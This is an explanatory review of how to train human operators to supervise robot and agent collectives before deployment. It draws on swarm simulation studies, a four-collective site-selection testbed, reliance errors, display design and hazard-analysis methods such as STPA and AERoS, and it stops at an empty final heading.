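# Training operators to handle emergent behaviour in human-collective teams before deployment

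## What is a human-collective team, and what is emergent behaviour in one?

A human-collective team is one or more people supervising large groups of robots or software agents. The robots or agents coordinate by following simple rules for responding to what they sense nearby, and the operator influences the group as a whole instead of steering each member. Researchers have proposed these teams for search and rescue, environmental monitoring, infrastructure support and military protection, where one person could not direct hundreds of machines individually.

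Group behaviour that arises from many small interactions can surprise both a system's designers and its operators. One proposed remedy is to teach operators, before deployment, the system's characteristic failure modes (failures that recur because of how it is built) and the commands that correct them. Most experiments on this kind of training concern conventional automation, and their results may not carry over to collectives, which differ from it in several ways.

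### Collectives and centrally planned robots

*Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) defines a robotic collective as a group of at least 50 robots that sense and communicate locally. The definition covers spatial swarms, whose members do similar things and position themselves relative to their neighbours, as fish do in a school. It also covers colonies, whose members take on different tasks and pool their information in one place, as honeybees do in a hive.

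Unlike other multi-robot systems, a collective has no central plan. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system that does have one. Software built around a large language model breaks a mission into subtasks and allocates them to robots, and the operator can correct the reading of the terrain, the breakdown of the task and the final allocation. The paper's title uses the word "swarm", so an operator can't identify the type of system from that word alone. It is more reliable to check for a list of assignments that somebody could read and amend, which a collective doesn't have. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe robots that produce coherent group behaviour from local perception, limited communication and simple decision rules. The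 group can therefore carry on when individual robots fail, but the operator has no plan to inspect in advance.

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) distinguishes operators' direct influence on a collective, such as selecting the robots' algorithm or controlling a few leaders, from indirect influence, such as changing the distance between robots or placing virtual markers for them to react to. In both cases, the effect spreads as the robots follow their own rules, so the same command can have different results depending on what the group is doing when it receives the command.

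Software agents can also form collectives. In METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an evaluation. Some of the agents took coordinating roles, so the group fits the definition imperfectly.

### How local rules produce group motion

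Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (2016), simulated robots that move at constant speed and can only change direction. Each robot sees some of the others, near ones more often than far ones, and computes three influences on its heading:

- Repulsion points away from robots that are too close.
- Orientation, or alignment, points along the average heading of the robot itself and its neighbours within a set radius.
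- Attraction points towards the positions of the robots it can see.

The robot adds the three and turns towards the sum. With suitable settings, these rules produce two stable patterns. In a flock, all the robots head the same way and the group's centre moves. In a torus, they circle a roughly stationary centre, which would suit a group that has to watch a perimeter. Both are examples of emergent behaviour, which means group patterns that no single member has instructions to produce.

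A flock forms as each robot responds to its neighbours. With alignment alone, robot i turns at a rate of approximately k/(n + 1) × Σ(θⱼ − θᵢ), where θᵢ is its heading, θⱼ is the heading of neighbour j, n is the number of neighbours and k sets how sharply robots turn. Each robot therefore turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, and all headings converge as long as the links between neighbours connect the whole group. Attraction keeps the flock together and repulsion prevents collisions. Brown and colleagues describe the flock and the torus as attractors, which are states to which the group returns after a small disturbance.

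### How recruitment produces a decision

Honeybees looking for a new nest make a best-of-n decision, which means choosing one option from n. Scouts find possible sites, inspect them and return to the colony to recruit others to the sites they favour. Once support for one site reaches a quorum, the bees fly there.

Cody and colleagues tested a robotic version, taken from earlier work by Reina and colleagues, that expresses this as probabilities. If Nᵢ of the N robots support site i, and the site has value vᵢ, an uncommitted robot in the hub joins its supporters with probability vᵢNᵢ/N. Supporters of rival sites inhibit a committed robot, returning it to the uncommitted pool, with a probability equal to the sum of the same quantity over those sites. Robots also drop poor sites more readily than good ones. Recruitment therefore creates positive feedback, because each robot that joins a site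 makes others more likely to join, and this effect is stronger for sites of higher value.

Distance can lead a collective to favour a worse site. Robots discover a far site later and take longer over each visit, so they advertise it less often. For example, in a collective of 200, a nearby site of value 0.7 might have 60 supporters while a distant site of value 1.0 has 20. The recruitment probabilities are then 0.21 and 0.10, so the worse site gains support faster. Cody and colleagues call this environmental bias and wrote a second model to counter it. That model holds back robots returning from near sites and multiplies the recruitment rate by the site's distance relative to the nearest site. If the two sites are 150 m and 350 m away, the distant site's recruitment probability rises to 0.23, compared with 0.21 for the nearby one.

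### A testbed with one operator and four collectives

Cody and colleagues built a simulation in which one operator supervises such decisions across four collectives, each with 200 unmanned aerial vehicles, in an area of about 2 km². The four hubs start 600 m apart in a square. Each collective can search up to 500 m from its hub, so the search areas overlap, as the designers intended. The area contains sixteen targets, and the operator sees a target only after a vehicle has found it and reported back. At the start, each hub has four targets 150, 250 or 350 m away. Their values range from 0.7 to 1.0, and vehicles estimate them with a 10% error. A decision is easy when the best target is close to the hub and hard when it is far away.

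Each collective has to find the highest-valued target in range, move its hub there and search again from the new position. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), a run ended after eight decisions, two per collective, or after six if ten minutes had passed.

Every vehicle is in one of four states. Uncommitted vehicles explore, or wait in the hub where others can recruit them. Favouring vehicles support a target, revisit it occasionally and try to recruit others. Committed vehicles have settled on a target, and executing vehicles are moving to it. In Roundtree and colleagues' account, a collective of 200 vehicles commits when 30% (60) favour one target, and begins to move at 50% (100). In Cody and colleagues' model, each vehicle infers a quorum without counting votes, when 15 messages in a row come from others in the same state that support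 the same site.

The operator has three commands, which reach the vehicles only inside the hub:

- *Investigate* moves ten uncommitted vehicles, 5% of the collective, to the favouring state for a target of the operator's choice. Repeating the command adds more support.
- *Abandon* returns the vehicles that favour a target to the uncommitted state. The collective ignores the target from then on, unless the operator cancels the command.
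- *Decide* ends the deliberation and sends the collective to the chosen target. The interface rejects the command until at least 30% of the collective supports that target.

The *decide* command requires the most care. After issuing it, the operator can no longer influence the collective, according to *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020).

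The researchers tested three decision models for the vehicles and two displays. The models were the original, the one that corrects for distance, and a baseline in which vehicles could explore but not build a consensus, so the operator had to do it for them. One display showed every vehicle on a map. The other showed each collective as a single icon with four quadrants, one per state, and each target as a square with a green half for value and a blue half for support. Twenty-eight people from a university campus and its surroundings used the icon display, after a five-minute introduction and five minutes of practice before each trial. The analysis of the map display covers another 28 people. Both groups had little time to learn how the collectives fail, and neither handled physical vehicles.

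### Emergence in the collective and in the whole team

The flock, the torus and the quorum are emergent behaviours of the collective because they arise from interactions among its members, and they would occur without an operator. A team can also have emergent behaviour of its own, because the operator reacts to the collective and the collective reacts to the operator's commands. *A Neuro-inspired Theory of Joint Human-Swarm Interaction* (2020) treats the operator and swarm as one loop that jointly pursues the system's goals. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) applies the same reasoning to society. It assumes that the behaviour of individuals alone may not be enough to deduce what a mixed group of people and machines will do.

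The testbed makes such a loop easy to construct. For example, an operator might notice early support for a mediocre target and issue *investigate* to learn more about it. Ten vehicles then switch to favouring the target and recruit others, and the blue half of the target brightens. The operator takes this as the collective's independent judgement, issues the command again, and finally issues *decide*. Six such commands would supply 60 supporters, the full 30%, if no vehicles dropped out and no others joined. The vehicles obeyed their rules and the operator followed the display. The error arose from the loop between them, which made the effect of the operator's own commands look like independent support for the target.

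Tests of the collective alone cannot reveal this, since they contain no commands. In one example, Brown and colleagues started simulated robots as a flock, let them settle for 25 seconds, and then had a simulated operator pull some of them towards a fixed point for 200 seconds to turn the flock into a torus. When the operator's input acted on headings, the influenced robots often circled in opposite directions. This kept the torus from forming fully, and real robots would have risked head-on collisions. Once the input stopped, the torus formed by itself. This is an instance of neglect benevolence, where a collective does better if the operator waits before giving the next command.

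The opposite manoeuvre, turning a torus into a flock, had a different problem. Input that drew robots towards a point produced a flock but stretched it, and the group usually fell back into a torus after the input ended. An operator who looked away once the flock formed would have misjudged what the swarm would do next. Testing the swarm without an operator would not have revealed this problem, because flock and torus are both stable when nobody interferes.

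Brown and colleagues rate simulated people commanding simulated robots as relatively weak evidence. Their operator also held one command constant and never responded to what the swarm did, so the study shows how commands affect the collective but not how the collective affects the person. Cody and colleagues used real people, and the accuracy and overall speed of the same decision models changed when operators joined. In their study of transparency's influence, Roundtree and colleagues asked whether the best decision model and the best display, each chosen in a separate evaluation, would also work best together. They were concerned that the combination might provoke operator behaviour that neither had provoked alone, and they found that no single combination provided the best transparency.

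Safety work on swarms has concentrated on the collective. *AERoS* (2023), a process for assuring the safety of emergent behaviour in robot swarms, proposes requirements on measures such as the number of collisions, the share of robots stopped outside the delivery site, and how close robots come to people. These requirements are sensible, but a swarm could meet all of them in trials without an operator and still behave unsafely under an operator's commands.

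What a tester includes in the system affects which emergent behaviour can appear, even without a human operator. In the testbed, two collectives with overlapping ranges can build support for the same target. The collective whose hub moves first takes the site, and the other returns to its old position, having used up a decision. A trial of four collectives without an operator could reveal this conflict, but a trial of a single collective could not. Participants had instructions to prevent the conflict, which made it a problem for the whole team.

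### Trust, reliance and their errors

Trust is an attitude that covers what the operator expects of the system and how willing they are to depend on it, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting, checking or overriding what the system does. An operator's reliance may not match their trust. An operator who distrusts a collective may still let it choose because the other three need attention, and an operator who trusts it may override it on a supervisor's orders.

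The terms for inappropriate reliance come from research on automation in general. The hypothetical examples below apply them to the testbed.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reliance | Accepting, or failing to check, what an automated system does when it is wrong | A collective moves to a nearby target of value 0.7 while a better one is visible in range, and the operator lets it go |
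| Under-reliance | Overriding or ignoring an automated system when it is right | The operator issues *abandon* for the best target just as support for it builds |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants | After three good choices the operator stops looking at a collective that often errs when the best target is far away |
| Automation bias | The tendency to use the system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information | The operator habitually goes by the blue of support and does not compare the green of value |
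| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not report it | Two collectives close in on one target, no message warns of it, and the operator does not notice |
| Commission error | Following an automated recommendation that is wrong | The display outlines a target that has passed 30% support, and the operator issues *decide* although a better target is in range |

Conventional aids usually give the operator a distinct output to accept or reject, such as an alarm or a recommended setting. A collective's output is a level of support that keeps changing, and the operator may have helped to create it. This can make it hard to tell when the operator relied on the system, or whether the judgement was the system's.

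The testbed records operator behaviour that is relevant to reliance. Cody and colleagues counted an intervention whenever an operator issued *abandon* for a target that already had at least 10% of the collective's support. This count does not measure trust, which Roundtree and colleagues explicitly excluded from their analysis of displays. It also combines good and bad overrides, since an operator may correct the collective by abandoning a poor target or under-rely on it by abandoning the best one. Telling these apart requires the true value of every target in range, which the experimenters knew because they had assigned the values.

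## Why train operators as well as improve the interface?

An operator must understand what a collective is doing to judge whether to override it. Transparency lets an operator understand what state a system is in, why it acts as it does and what it is likely to do next. Roundtree and colleagues name three ways to achieve transparency, drawn from research on human-machine systems in general. Designers can add features such as status reports, feedback, planning tools and prompts. They can also follow guidelines such as the Gestalt principles, which describe how people see separate items as one group, or train the operators and the system.

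Research on displays of collectives has concentrated on features and guidelines. Most of the evaluations that Roundtree and colleagues reviewed used training only to teach participants the interface and did not compare training strategies. The field is also small. In their study of transparency, Roundtree and colleagues counted six evaluations of its effect on interaction with spatial swarms and one of its effect on interaction with colonies. Researchers therefore know much more about how displays can help operators of collectives than about what training adds.

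### What a better display can do

Roundtree and colleagues compared the testbed's two displays, the map showing every vehicle and the icons representing whole collectives. They analysed the first twelve decisions that each of 56 people made using the decision model that corrects for distance, and also ran that model without an operator.

| Measure | No operator | Map display | Icon display |
|---|---|---|---|
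| Mean decision time | 4.8 min | 4.3 min | 4.0 min |
| Decisions that chose the best target | 74–75% | 75% | 88% |
| The same, easy decisions | 77% | 81% | 94% |
| The same, hard decisions | 62–64% | 66% | 81% |
| Correct answers to questions about the situation | – | 65% | 90% |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | – | 4.89 | 5.82 |

Operators with the map display chose the best target about one percentage point more often than the collectives did alone. Operators with the icon display did so about 14 points more often. If the display caused this difference, then whether supervision was worthwhile depended largely on the display.

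Factors other than the display could have affected the results, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to displays. The map group took part at Oregon State University and the icon group at Vanderbilt University, in separate evaluations. Only the order of easy and hard trials was random. The map group rated itself higher at video games (4.61 against 3.61 out of 7), which should have helped it if anything, but the sites may have differed in other ways. The statistical tests also treated the 672 decisions as separate observations, although each person made twelve of them, so the results look more certain than they are. Many of the wrong choices were near misses. On a scale from 67 to 100, the targets the teams chose averaged 90.3 with the map and 92.1 with the icons, which was not a significant difference.

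The understanding scores are participants' own ratings of how often they understood the collectives, from never (1) to always (7). Their commands suggest a weaker understanding. Participants abandoned the highest-valued target 44% of the time with the icon display and 32% with the map, though the difference between displays was not significant. Some of these commands may have been deliberate, since operators had to keep two collectives from moving to the same place. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the green half of each icon did not make value obvious enough. They suggest testing a larger green area and repeating the objective many times during training.

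### Recognising, predicting and controlling a swarm

A better display may help with one part of the operator's job but not another. Walker (2017) examined the parts separately in four experiments with simulated swarms, reported in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*.

In the recognition experiment, 72 people watched 20-second videos of 2,048 robots gathering at a point (rendezvous), flocking or dispersing, while some of the robots moved at random. After each correct answer, the next video of that behaviour contained more random robots. On average, people still recognised a behaviour when 85% of the robots were moving randomly. Rendezvous was the easiest to recognise, and longer viewing helped with flocking, where the robots need time to align. *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) reports the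 same order of difficulty, but it seems to be an earlier account of this work, so the two should not count as independent evidence. Participants did worst when every robot moved randomly, often seeing organised behaviour where there was none. An operator who makes this error could wait for a swarm to finish a manoeuvre it has not started.

In the prediction experiment, 26 people drew the outline they expected a swarm of 256 robots to have at the end of a 30-second trial. Walker scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true outline by the total area the two covered. People scored 50.5% with a display of every robot and 51.2% with a display of only the swarm's centre and two ellipses. They scored 45.5% and 46.9% with two displays that showed a small set of "leader" robots. Predictions were therefore no less accurate with the ellipses than with the full display, although the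 ellipses need only 34 numbers per update instead of 768.

Predictions are most useful when they come early, but the choice of display mattered less for early predictions. For drawings from the first 15 seconds, Walker found no overall difference between the four displays, though some differences remained for rendezvous and dispersion. Early predictions of flocking scored only 25%. A display of the present state helps little with a behaviour that has yet to take shape, so operators have to rely on their knowledge of how such swarms develop.

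In the control experiment, 21 people steered a flocking swarm past obstacles to a goal 80 metres away. They took similar times with three of the displays and longer only with the one that showed leaders at the swarm's edge. Walker also paused each trial to ask where the swarm was and which way it was heading. More accurate answers were associated with faster arrival, but accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in times, so knowing the swarm's state was evidently a small part of steering it well.

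In the trust experiment, 22 people searched for 100 hidden targets with 32 robots. One group's display also showed lines between robots in contact and a graph of the swarm's size and recent finds. This group did not find significantly more targets, and it reported a higher workload and, afterwards, lower trust in the swarm. Walker attributes this to the position of the graph, which drew people's eyes away from the robots. In some trials he also weakened the robots' tendency to align with each other at five moments, to imitate faults. Reported trust was no lower in those trials, so it is unclear whether anyone noticed the faults. With 22 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the extra information, but it does show that adding information to a display can increase operators' workload and lower their trust.

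### What a display cannot do

The link between the operator and the collective can limit what a display shows. Walker gives the example of 200 robots that each report two coordinates, a heading and a speed as 16-bit numbers. One update takes 12,800 bits, so 60 updates a second would take 768,000 bits a second. Some remote links could carry many updates a second, but a link to the deep ocean could not. Summaries such as the ellipses save bandwidth by leaving out the individual robots, so an operator who sees only the summary may miss the few that have gone wrong.

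Delay is harder to offset with a better interface. In an earlier experiment that Walker describes, information took 10 seconds to travel each way between a swarm and its operator. One display showed where each robot would be 20 seconds later if it kept to its course. People with this prediction found more targets than people without it, but fewer than people who had no delay. Roundtree and colleagues report that the prediction made up for the delay completely, but Walker's less favourable account is probably more reliable because he was the experiment's lead author. The prediction also ignored the robots' effects on each other, which are the source of emergent behaviour.

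Clutter grows with the size of the collective. Each vehicle on the testbed's map took up 64 square pixels, so all 800 covered about 2.5% of the screen. With vehicles of the same size and no overlaps, one collective of 10,000 would cover 31%, and four would need more than the whole screen. Icons solve this problem but hide the vehicles' movement, and operators with the icon display opened more information windows to make up for it. One window for a target and one for a collective together covered more of the screen than the 800 vehicles did.

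A display also depends on what its designers expected. The testbed's icon has a quadrant for each of the four states in the decision model. During the trials, a few vehicles lost their collective when its hub moved, and the icon had no quadrant for lost vehicles.

A display cannot be more reliable than the information the collective sends. In their study of transparency's influence, Roundtree and colleagues describe an evaluation of a colony in which low operator influence worked best when information about sites was reliable, and high influence worked best when it was inaccurate or incomplete. Operators therefore need to know whether the information is reliable, but a display that draws on faulty reports may look normal.

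### The repeated *abandon* commands

The lost vehicles seem to have caused a misunderstanding that either a new display or training could address. One *abandon* command per target is enough, but some operators in Roundtree and colleagues' study repeated it. At least half of the participants with each display never did this, and surplus commands were rare, averaging 1.2% with the map and 2.7% with the icons. However, they reached 25% on hard decisions for at least one participant with the icon display.

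Roundtree and colleagues offer an explanation that they did not test. The *abandon* command reaches vehicles only inside the hub, so a lost vehicle never receives it and may keep visiting the target. If it does, the target's information window still shows some support. An operator who checks the window sees a number above zero, concludes that the command has failed and sends it again. The command log may have made this worse. The light beside an *investigate* command turned from green to red once ten vehicles had acknowledged it, but the light beside *abandon* stayed green while the command was in force, so operators had no signal that it had taken effect.

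Roundtree and colleagues propose only changes to the display. The window could report zero support as soon as the operator issues *abandon*, a red bar could mark the collective that has abandoned the target, and the map could stop drawing lost vehicles after a time. These changes would help every operator immediately, without requiring them to remember anything. Reporting zero would match what operators expect, but the number would be false while any vehicle still favoured the target, and it would hide the fact that some vehicles are out of contact.

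Training could explain the number without changing it. Instructors would teach that commands travel through the hub, that a few vehicles may miss them, and that leftover support after one *abandon* is normal. An operator who understood this could apply it elsewhere, for example when fewer vehicles than expected respond to an *investigate* command. But they would have to remember it while supervising three other collectives. Alternatively, the software could reject the duplicate command. The interface already rejects some invalid commands, such as a premature *decide*, and explains why. Nobody has compared these remedies, but rejecting the duplicate looks like the most worthwhile one for an error this rare and minor.

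### Training as transparency before use

The explanation about the hub gives the operator the same kind of information as a good display, only earlier. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens makes this connection for conventional automation, such as autopilots and driver assistance. He distinguishes transparency "on line", while the automation is running, from transparency "off line", before anyone uses it. On-line transparency includes intuitive displays, the system's estimate of its own reliability, reasons for a recommendation, and access to the raw data. Off-line transparency is training in how the automation works, how it could fail and under what conditions. In one of his examples, a self-driving car's sensor cannot detect low-contrast objects in poor visibility. A driver who learns this beforehand can take over when fog comes down, without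 waiting for a warning that the sensor may be unable to trigger.

Unlike a display, training before deployment uses no bandwidth or screen space and takes no attention away from the mission. On-line information can distract users or add to their workload, as Walker's side graph appears to have done, so Wickens advises designers to keep it simple. In training, an instructor can spend an hour explaining a mechanism that would not fit on a screen.

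The useful explanation of a collective's behaviour is often about how its members influence each other. In the testbed, for example, nearby targets get a head start. An operator who knows this has a reason to look at distant targets when a near one gains early support. Both displays show which target has support, but neither shows that reason, so an operator without the explanation could easily mistake a head start for a sign of quality.

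Wickens cites a review of 15 studies of transparency in conventional automation, of which 12 found that transparency reduced the harm when automation failed and none found that it increased the harm. He does not separate on-line from off-line methods, so the count cannot show that explaining a system in advance works as well as displaying its state. He also recommends that trainees experience a failure, because knowing about one may not be enough to change their behaviour.

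### The case for changing the design first

Safety engineers have long objected to relying on training. MIL-STD-882E (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, ranks ways of dealing with a hazard and puts training in the lowest category. The ranking was written for military systems in general, not specifically for collectives, but it is easy to apply to one. The right-hand column shows possible measures against the conflict that arises when two of the testbed's collectives pursue the same target.

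| Order of precedence | Possible measure in the testbed |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard through design selection | Give the collectives search areas that never overlap |
| Reduce the risk through design alteration | Let the collective that arrives second decide again |
| Add engineered features or devices | Lock a target once one collective has committed to it |
| Provide warning devices | Alert the operator when two collectives support one target |
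| Use signage, procedures, training and protective equipment | Tell operators to watch for the conflict and prevent it |

The experimenters used the last of these measures, which was reasonable in a study of how people supervise collectives. In a deployed system, however, a safety engineer would ask why nobody had tried the other four.

The main argument for the ranking is that training depends on a person's memory and attention. A locked target stays locked however the operator performs, whereas a trained operator has to notice the conflict, recall what it means, choose the right command and issue it in time. In the testbed, four collectives that each take about four minutes per decision produce roughly one decision a minute, so the operator may be busy elsewhere when the conflict develops. Skills also fade between training and use, and new staff arrive without them. A developer who can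 write "operators will receive training" beside a hazard also has less reason to remove it, and the operator is blamed when the failure comes.

Results from the testbed support the objection. Cody and colleagues changed the decision model to correct its bias towards nearby sites, although an instructor could have warned operators about it instead. According to Roundtree and colleagues, the corrected model was slower without an operator but 57% more accurate on hard decisions than the original. No study on this testbed has varied the training, so none has shown a training effect as large as the difference between the map and icon displays, though that comparison has weaknesses. Roundtree and colleagues also write that training can even out differences between operators but should only supplement the system's design.

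The objection is right that design work should come first, but that doesn't mean design work will be enough. Even with the corrected model, collectives without an operator chose wrongly in more than a third of hard decisions. Operators using the icon display cut this to about a fifth.

Removing a hazard can also remove a benefit. Search areas that never overlap would prevent conflicts over targets, but they would also stop a collective from taking a good site just across the boundary. A collective needs positive feedback to reach a decision, but the same feedback can lock in a poor choice. Wickens describes the same trade-off for conventional automation, where giving the machine less to do makes its failures less serious but also makes it less useful.

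Engineers can only design out hazards they have identified, and some failures caused by emergent behaviour appear only once people start issuing commands. By then, the vehicles and their software may be expensive to change, but instructors can add a newly discovered failure to a course within days. However, a course cannot list a failure that nobody has seen either. At best, an operator who understands the local rules can reason about an unfamiliar situation, but no study described here tested whether operators do so.

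### Training as a complement and as a substitute

Training should complement interface improvements by covering the problems they leave unsolved. These include failures that designers cannot remove without losing the collective's benefits, and limits of the display, such as how old its information is and which vehicles it leaves out. Operators also need training in judgements that depend on the mission, such as whether a distant site is worth the extra time. A display can support some of these judgements, and showing robots' headings and speeds has helped operators to time their commands, but operators still have to know how to use the information.

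The case for training as a substitute is much weaker. MIL-STD-882E advises against using training, procedures, signs and protective equipment as the only protection against hazards in its two most severe categories, which include deaths and permanent disabilities. A collective that could fly into people would need engineered limits on where it can go, however well its operators understood it. Training alone is easier to defend when a failure would be minor and reversible, or for a short period while engineers prepare a fix.

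Designers and instructors also need to coordinate, because a change to the interface can make earlier training wrong. Suppose operators have learned to read leftover support after *abandon* as a sign of lost vehicles, and an update makes the window show zero instead. They would take the zero to mean that every vehicle had received the command, even though some might still be out of contact.

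## Which failures and commands should the training cover?

A course that has to be ready before deployment needs a list of failures to teach before incidents can supply one. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from MIT, is one way to produce that list. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* states that analysts can start using it while a system is still a concept.

### Deriving the list with STPA

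STPA treats safety as a control problem. Analysts identify commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, then look for reasons a person or software might still issue them. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes the method can reveal.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies an extended version of STPA to Valkyrie, a drone system that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment uses in a five-day certification course. Trainees spent a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days flying. They alternated between two roles, one for assigning and monitoring tasks and one for launches, landings and batteries. They managed at most three drones, so the findings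 concern small teams of autonomous drones, not collectives of 50 or more robots.

The method would work the same way for a collective. The steps below are the ones Stensrud and colleagues followed, with hypothetical examples from the testbed.

1. **Define losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome to prevent, and a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to it. Settling at a poor site would be a loss. The matching hazard is a collective that has committed to one target while a better one is in range.
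2. **Model the control structure.** Analysts draw who controls what, and what information comes back. For the testbed, every command and report would pass through the hub, so the drawing makes it obvious that the operator cannot control a vehicle outside it.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts ask when it would be hazardous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to leave it in force for the wrong length of time. *Decide* is unsafe if a nearby target reaches 30% support before any vehicle has returned from a better, distant one. *Abandon* is unsafe if the operator forgets to cancel it once the reason for it has gone.
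4. **Work out causal scenarios.** Analysts ask why an operator would do this. The map looks the same whether no better target exists or no vehicle has reported it yet. An operator could easily take the second case for the first.

The fourth step is the most useful to an instructor because it describes what the operator sees, believes and does. In this case, the exercise would keep the best target off the map until late in the decision.

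### Failures without a faulty part

Older methods of analysis look for component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson points out that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed, and both methods can miss these. For example, when two of the testbed's collectives pursue the same target, one of them wastes a decision, even if all 400 vehicles are working properly.

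Johnson (2017) argued in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* that existing methods gave limited guidance on coordination between decision-makers who depend on each other, and extended STPA to cover it. Analysts using the extended version also check interactions against nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding.

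Stensrud and colleagues found problems with several of these elements in the Valkyrie course. Trainees sometimes misjudged whether a colleague was giving an order or a suggestion, particularly when they swapped roles. Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them, so they missed cues or responded late. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would persist with its task. Proposed remedies included clearer displays of task status and authority, exercises against adversaries that change their behaviour, and stronger fail-safe software.

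The study shows how to turn coordination problems into requirements for designers and exercises for trainees. It is weaker evidence that STPA finds problems in advance, because observers had already noticed many of them on the course. Stensrud and colleagues write that the resulting measures improved coordination, but report no comparison with operators who went without them.

### What AERoS adds for emergent behaviour

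STPA examines commands, so it suits the loop between an operator and a collective. *AERoS* focuses on the group behaviour. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, the data, the design of the behaviour, its verification and its deployment. The running example is a swarm of robots that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom.

Developers trace how faults in single robots could spread through their neighbours and become a hazard for the whole swarm, such as a blocked walkway. They then set limits for faultless operation, operation with faults and the worst acceptable case. In the cloakroom, fewer than 10% of the robots must be stationary outside the delivery site at any time. A robot counts as stationary after 10 seconds without moving. If a tenth of the swarm loses all communication, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%.

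An operator could use limits like these to recognise when ordinary variation has become a failure, which is hard to judge by eye in a group that is always changing. Developers also have to simulate the faults to test the limits, and instructors could reuse the simulations as exercises. Before deployment, developers log how they expect everyday behaviour to differ from behaviour in tests. An instructor could use this log as the first draft of a syllabus.

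*AERoS* also limits the operator's load. One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots, and fewer than five may request help at the same time. Because this assumes people deal with individual robots, the limits would not transfer to the testbed, where one operator supervises 800 vehicles by addressing whole collectives. The evidence for the process is limited. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the developers checked all but one of them in a simulation of a laboratory 4 m square, but they have not yet worked through the whole process for any single system.

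### One sign with several causes

Hazard analysis sorts failures by cause, but operators see only what appears on a screen, where different causes can look the same. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 swarm experts to explain two hypothetical failures during a search for hurricane survivors. In one, a swarm of drones suddenly stopped before reaching its destination. The experts suggested that the drones might be recharging as planned, avoiding obstacles or waiting for slower members. An operator who assumed a breakdown could interrupt a swarm that was working normally.

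In the other case, the swarm failed to find every casualty. Across the study, the experts' explanations fell into six categories:

| Category | Explanations | Questions to diagnose the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the robots | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Allocation of robots to tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design of the swarm | 5 | 6 |

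The counts show what came to the experts' minds, not how often real swarms fail in each way. Even so, the experts blamed communication far more often than they asked about it. Training could correct this by teaching operators to check whether the robots are communicating before looking for a more complicated explanation.

### Favouring an option because it is easy to evaluate

Environmental bias, the pull towards nearby sites, is the best-documented failure in the testbed. Cody and colleagues ran the original and corrected decision models with and without operators, and the baseline model only with operators. The table gives the share of decisions that chose the best target and the mean time per decision.

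| Decision model | Easy, no operator | Easy, with operator | Hard, no operator | Hard, with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70%, 2.2 min | 95%, 2.1 min | 7%, 3.2 min | 56%, 4.2 min |
| Corrected for distance | 77%, 4.2 min | 94%, 3.4 min | 64%, 5.8 min | 81%, 4.7 min |
| No consensus-building | – | 96%, 4.7 min | – | 88%, 6.2 min |

On hard decisions, where the best target was far away, the correction raised accuracy by 57 percentage points without an operator and by 25 points with one. The paper's abstract gives these percentage-point gains as 57% and 25%. In relative terms, the collective without an operator became about nine times as accurate.

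The original model often chose a poor nearby site quickly, even after its vehicles had discovered the best one. Operators can spot this failure when support grows quickly for a near target while a distant target with a brighter green half has little. *Investigate* helps if the operator uses it for the distant target. With the original model, operators who issued it more often made more accurate hard decisions (a correlation of 0.62). *Abandon* can limit support for the near target, while an early *decide* commits the collective to the wrong one.

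These results strongly support removing this failure from the algorithm. The corrected collective was more accurate on hard decisions by itself (64%) than people were with the original (56%). Operators also overrode the original more than twice as often, with 4.8 interventions per person against 2.2. Correcting the algorithm also made the team less dependent on who was operating it. With the original model, operators who scored well on a test of mentally rotating shapes were more accurate on hard decisions, but Cody and colleagues found no such link for the corrected model.

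Practice did not make the bias obvious either. After a 20-minute trial with each model, operators ranked the two equally for performance, responsiveness and ease of comprehension. An instructor would probably have to explain the bias, because people can correct it repeatedly without recognising the pattern.

Training is still worth considering here. Operators had little practice, so the experiment cannot show what they would have achieved with the original model after thorough training in the bias. The correction also made easy decisions with operators take 1.3 minutes longer, without making them more accurate. If good sites are usually close and time is short, the original model with a well-trained operator might be the better choice.

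Operators also need to know which model the collective is running. The correction increases recruitment for more distant sites, whatever their value. Suppose a site of value 1.0 at 150 m and a site of value 0.7 at 350 m each have 20 supporters in a collective of 200. The recruitment probability is 0.10 for the better site and 0.16 for the worse one. Other parts of the model also delay support for near sites, so it may sometimes wrongly favour a distant one. An operator who had learned only to distrust near sites would make this error worse.

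### Convergence, fragmentation and stalled decisions

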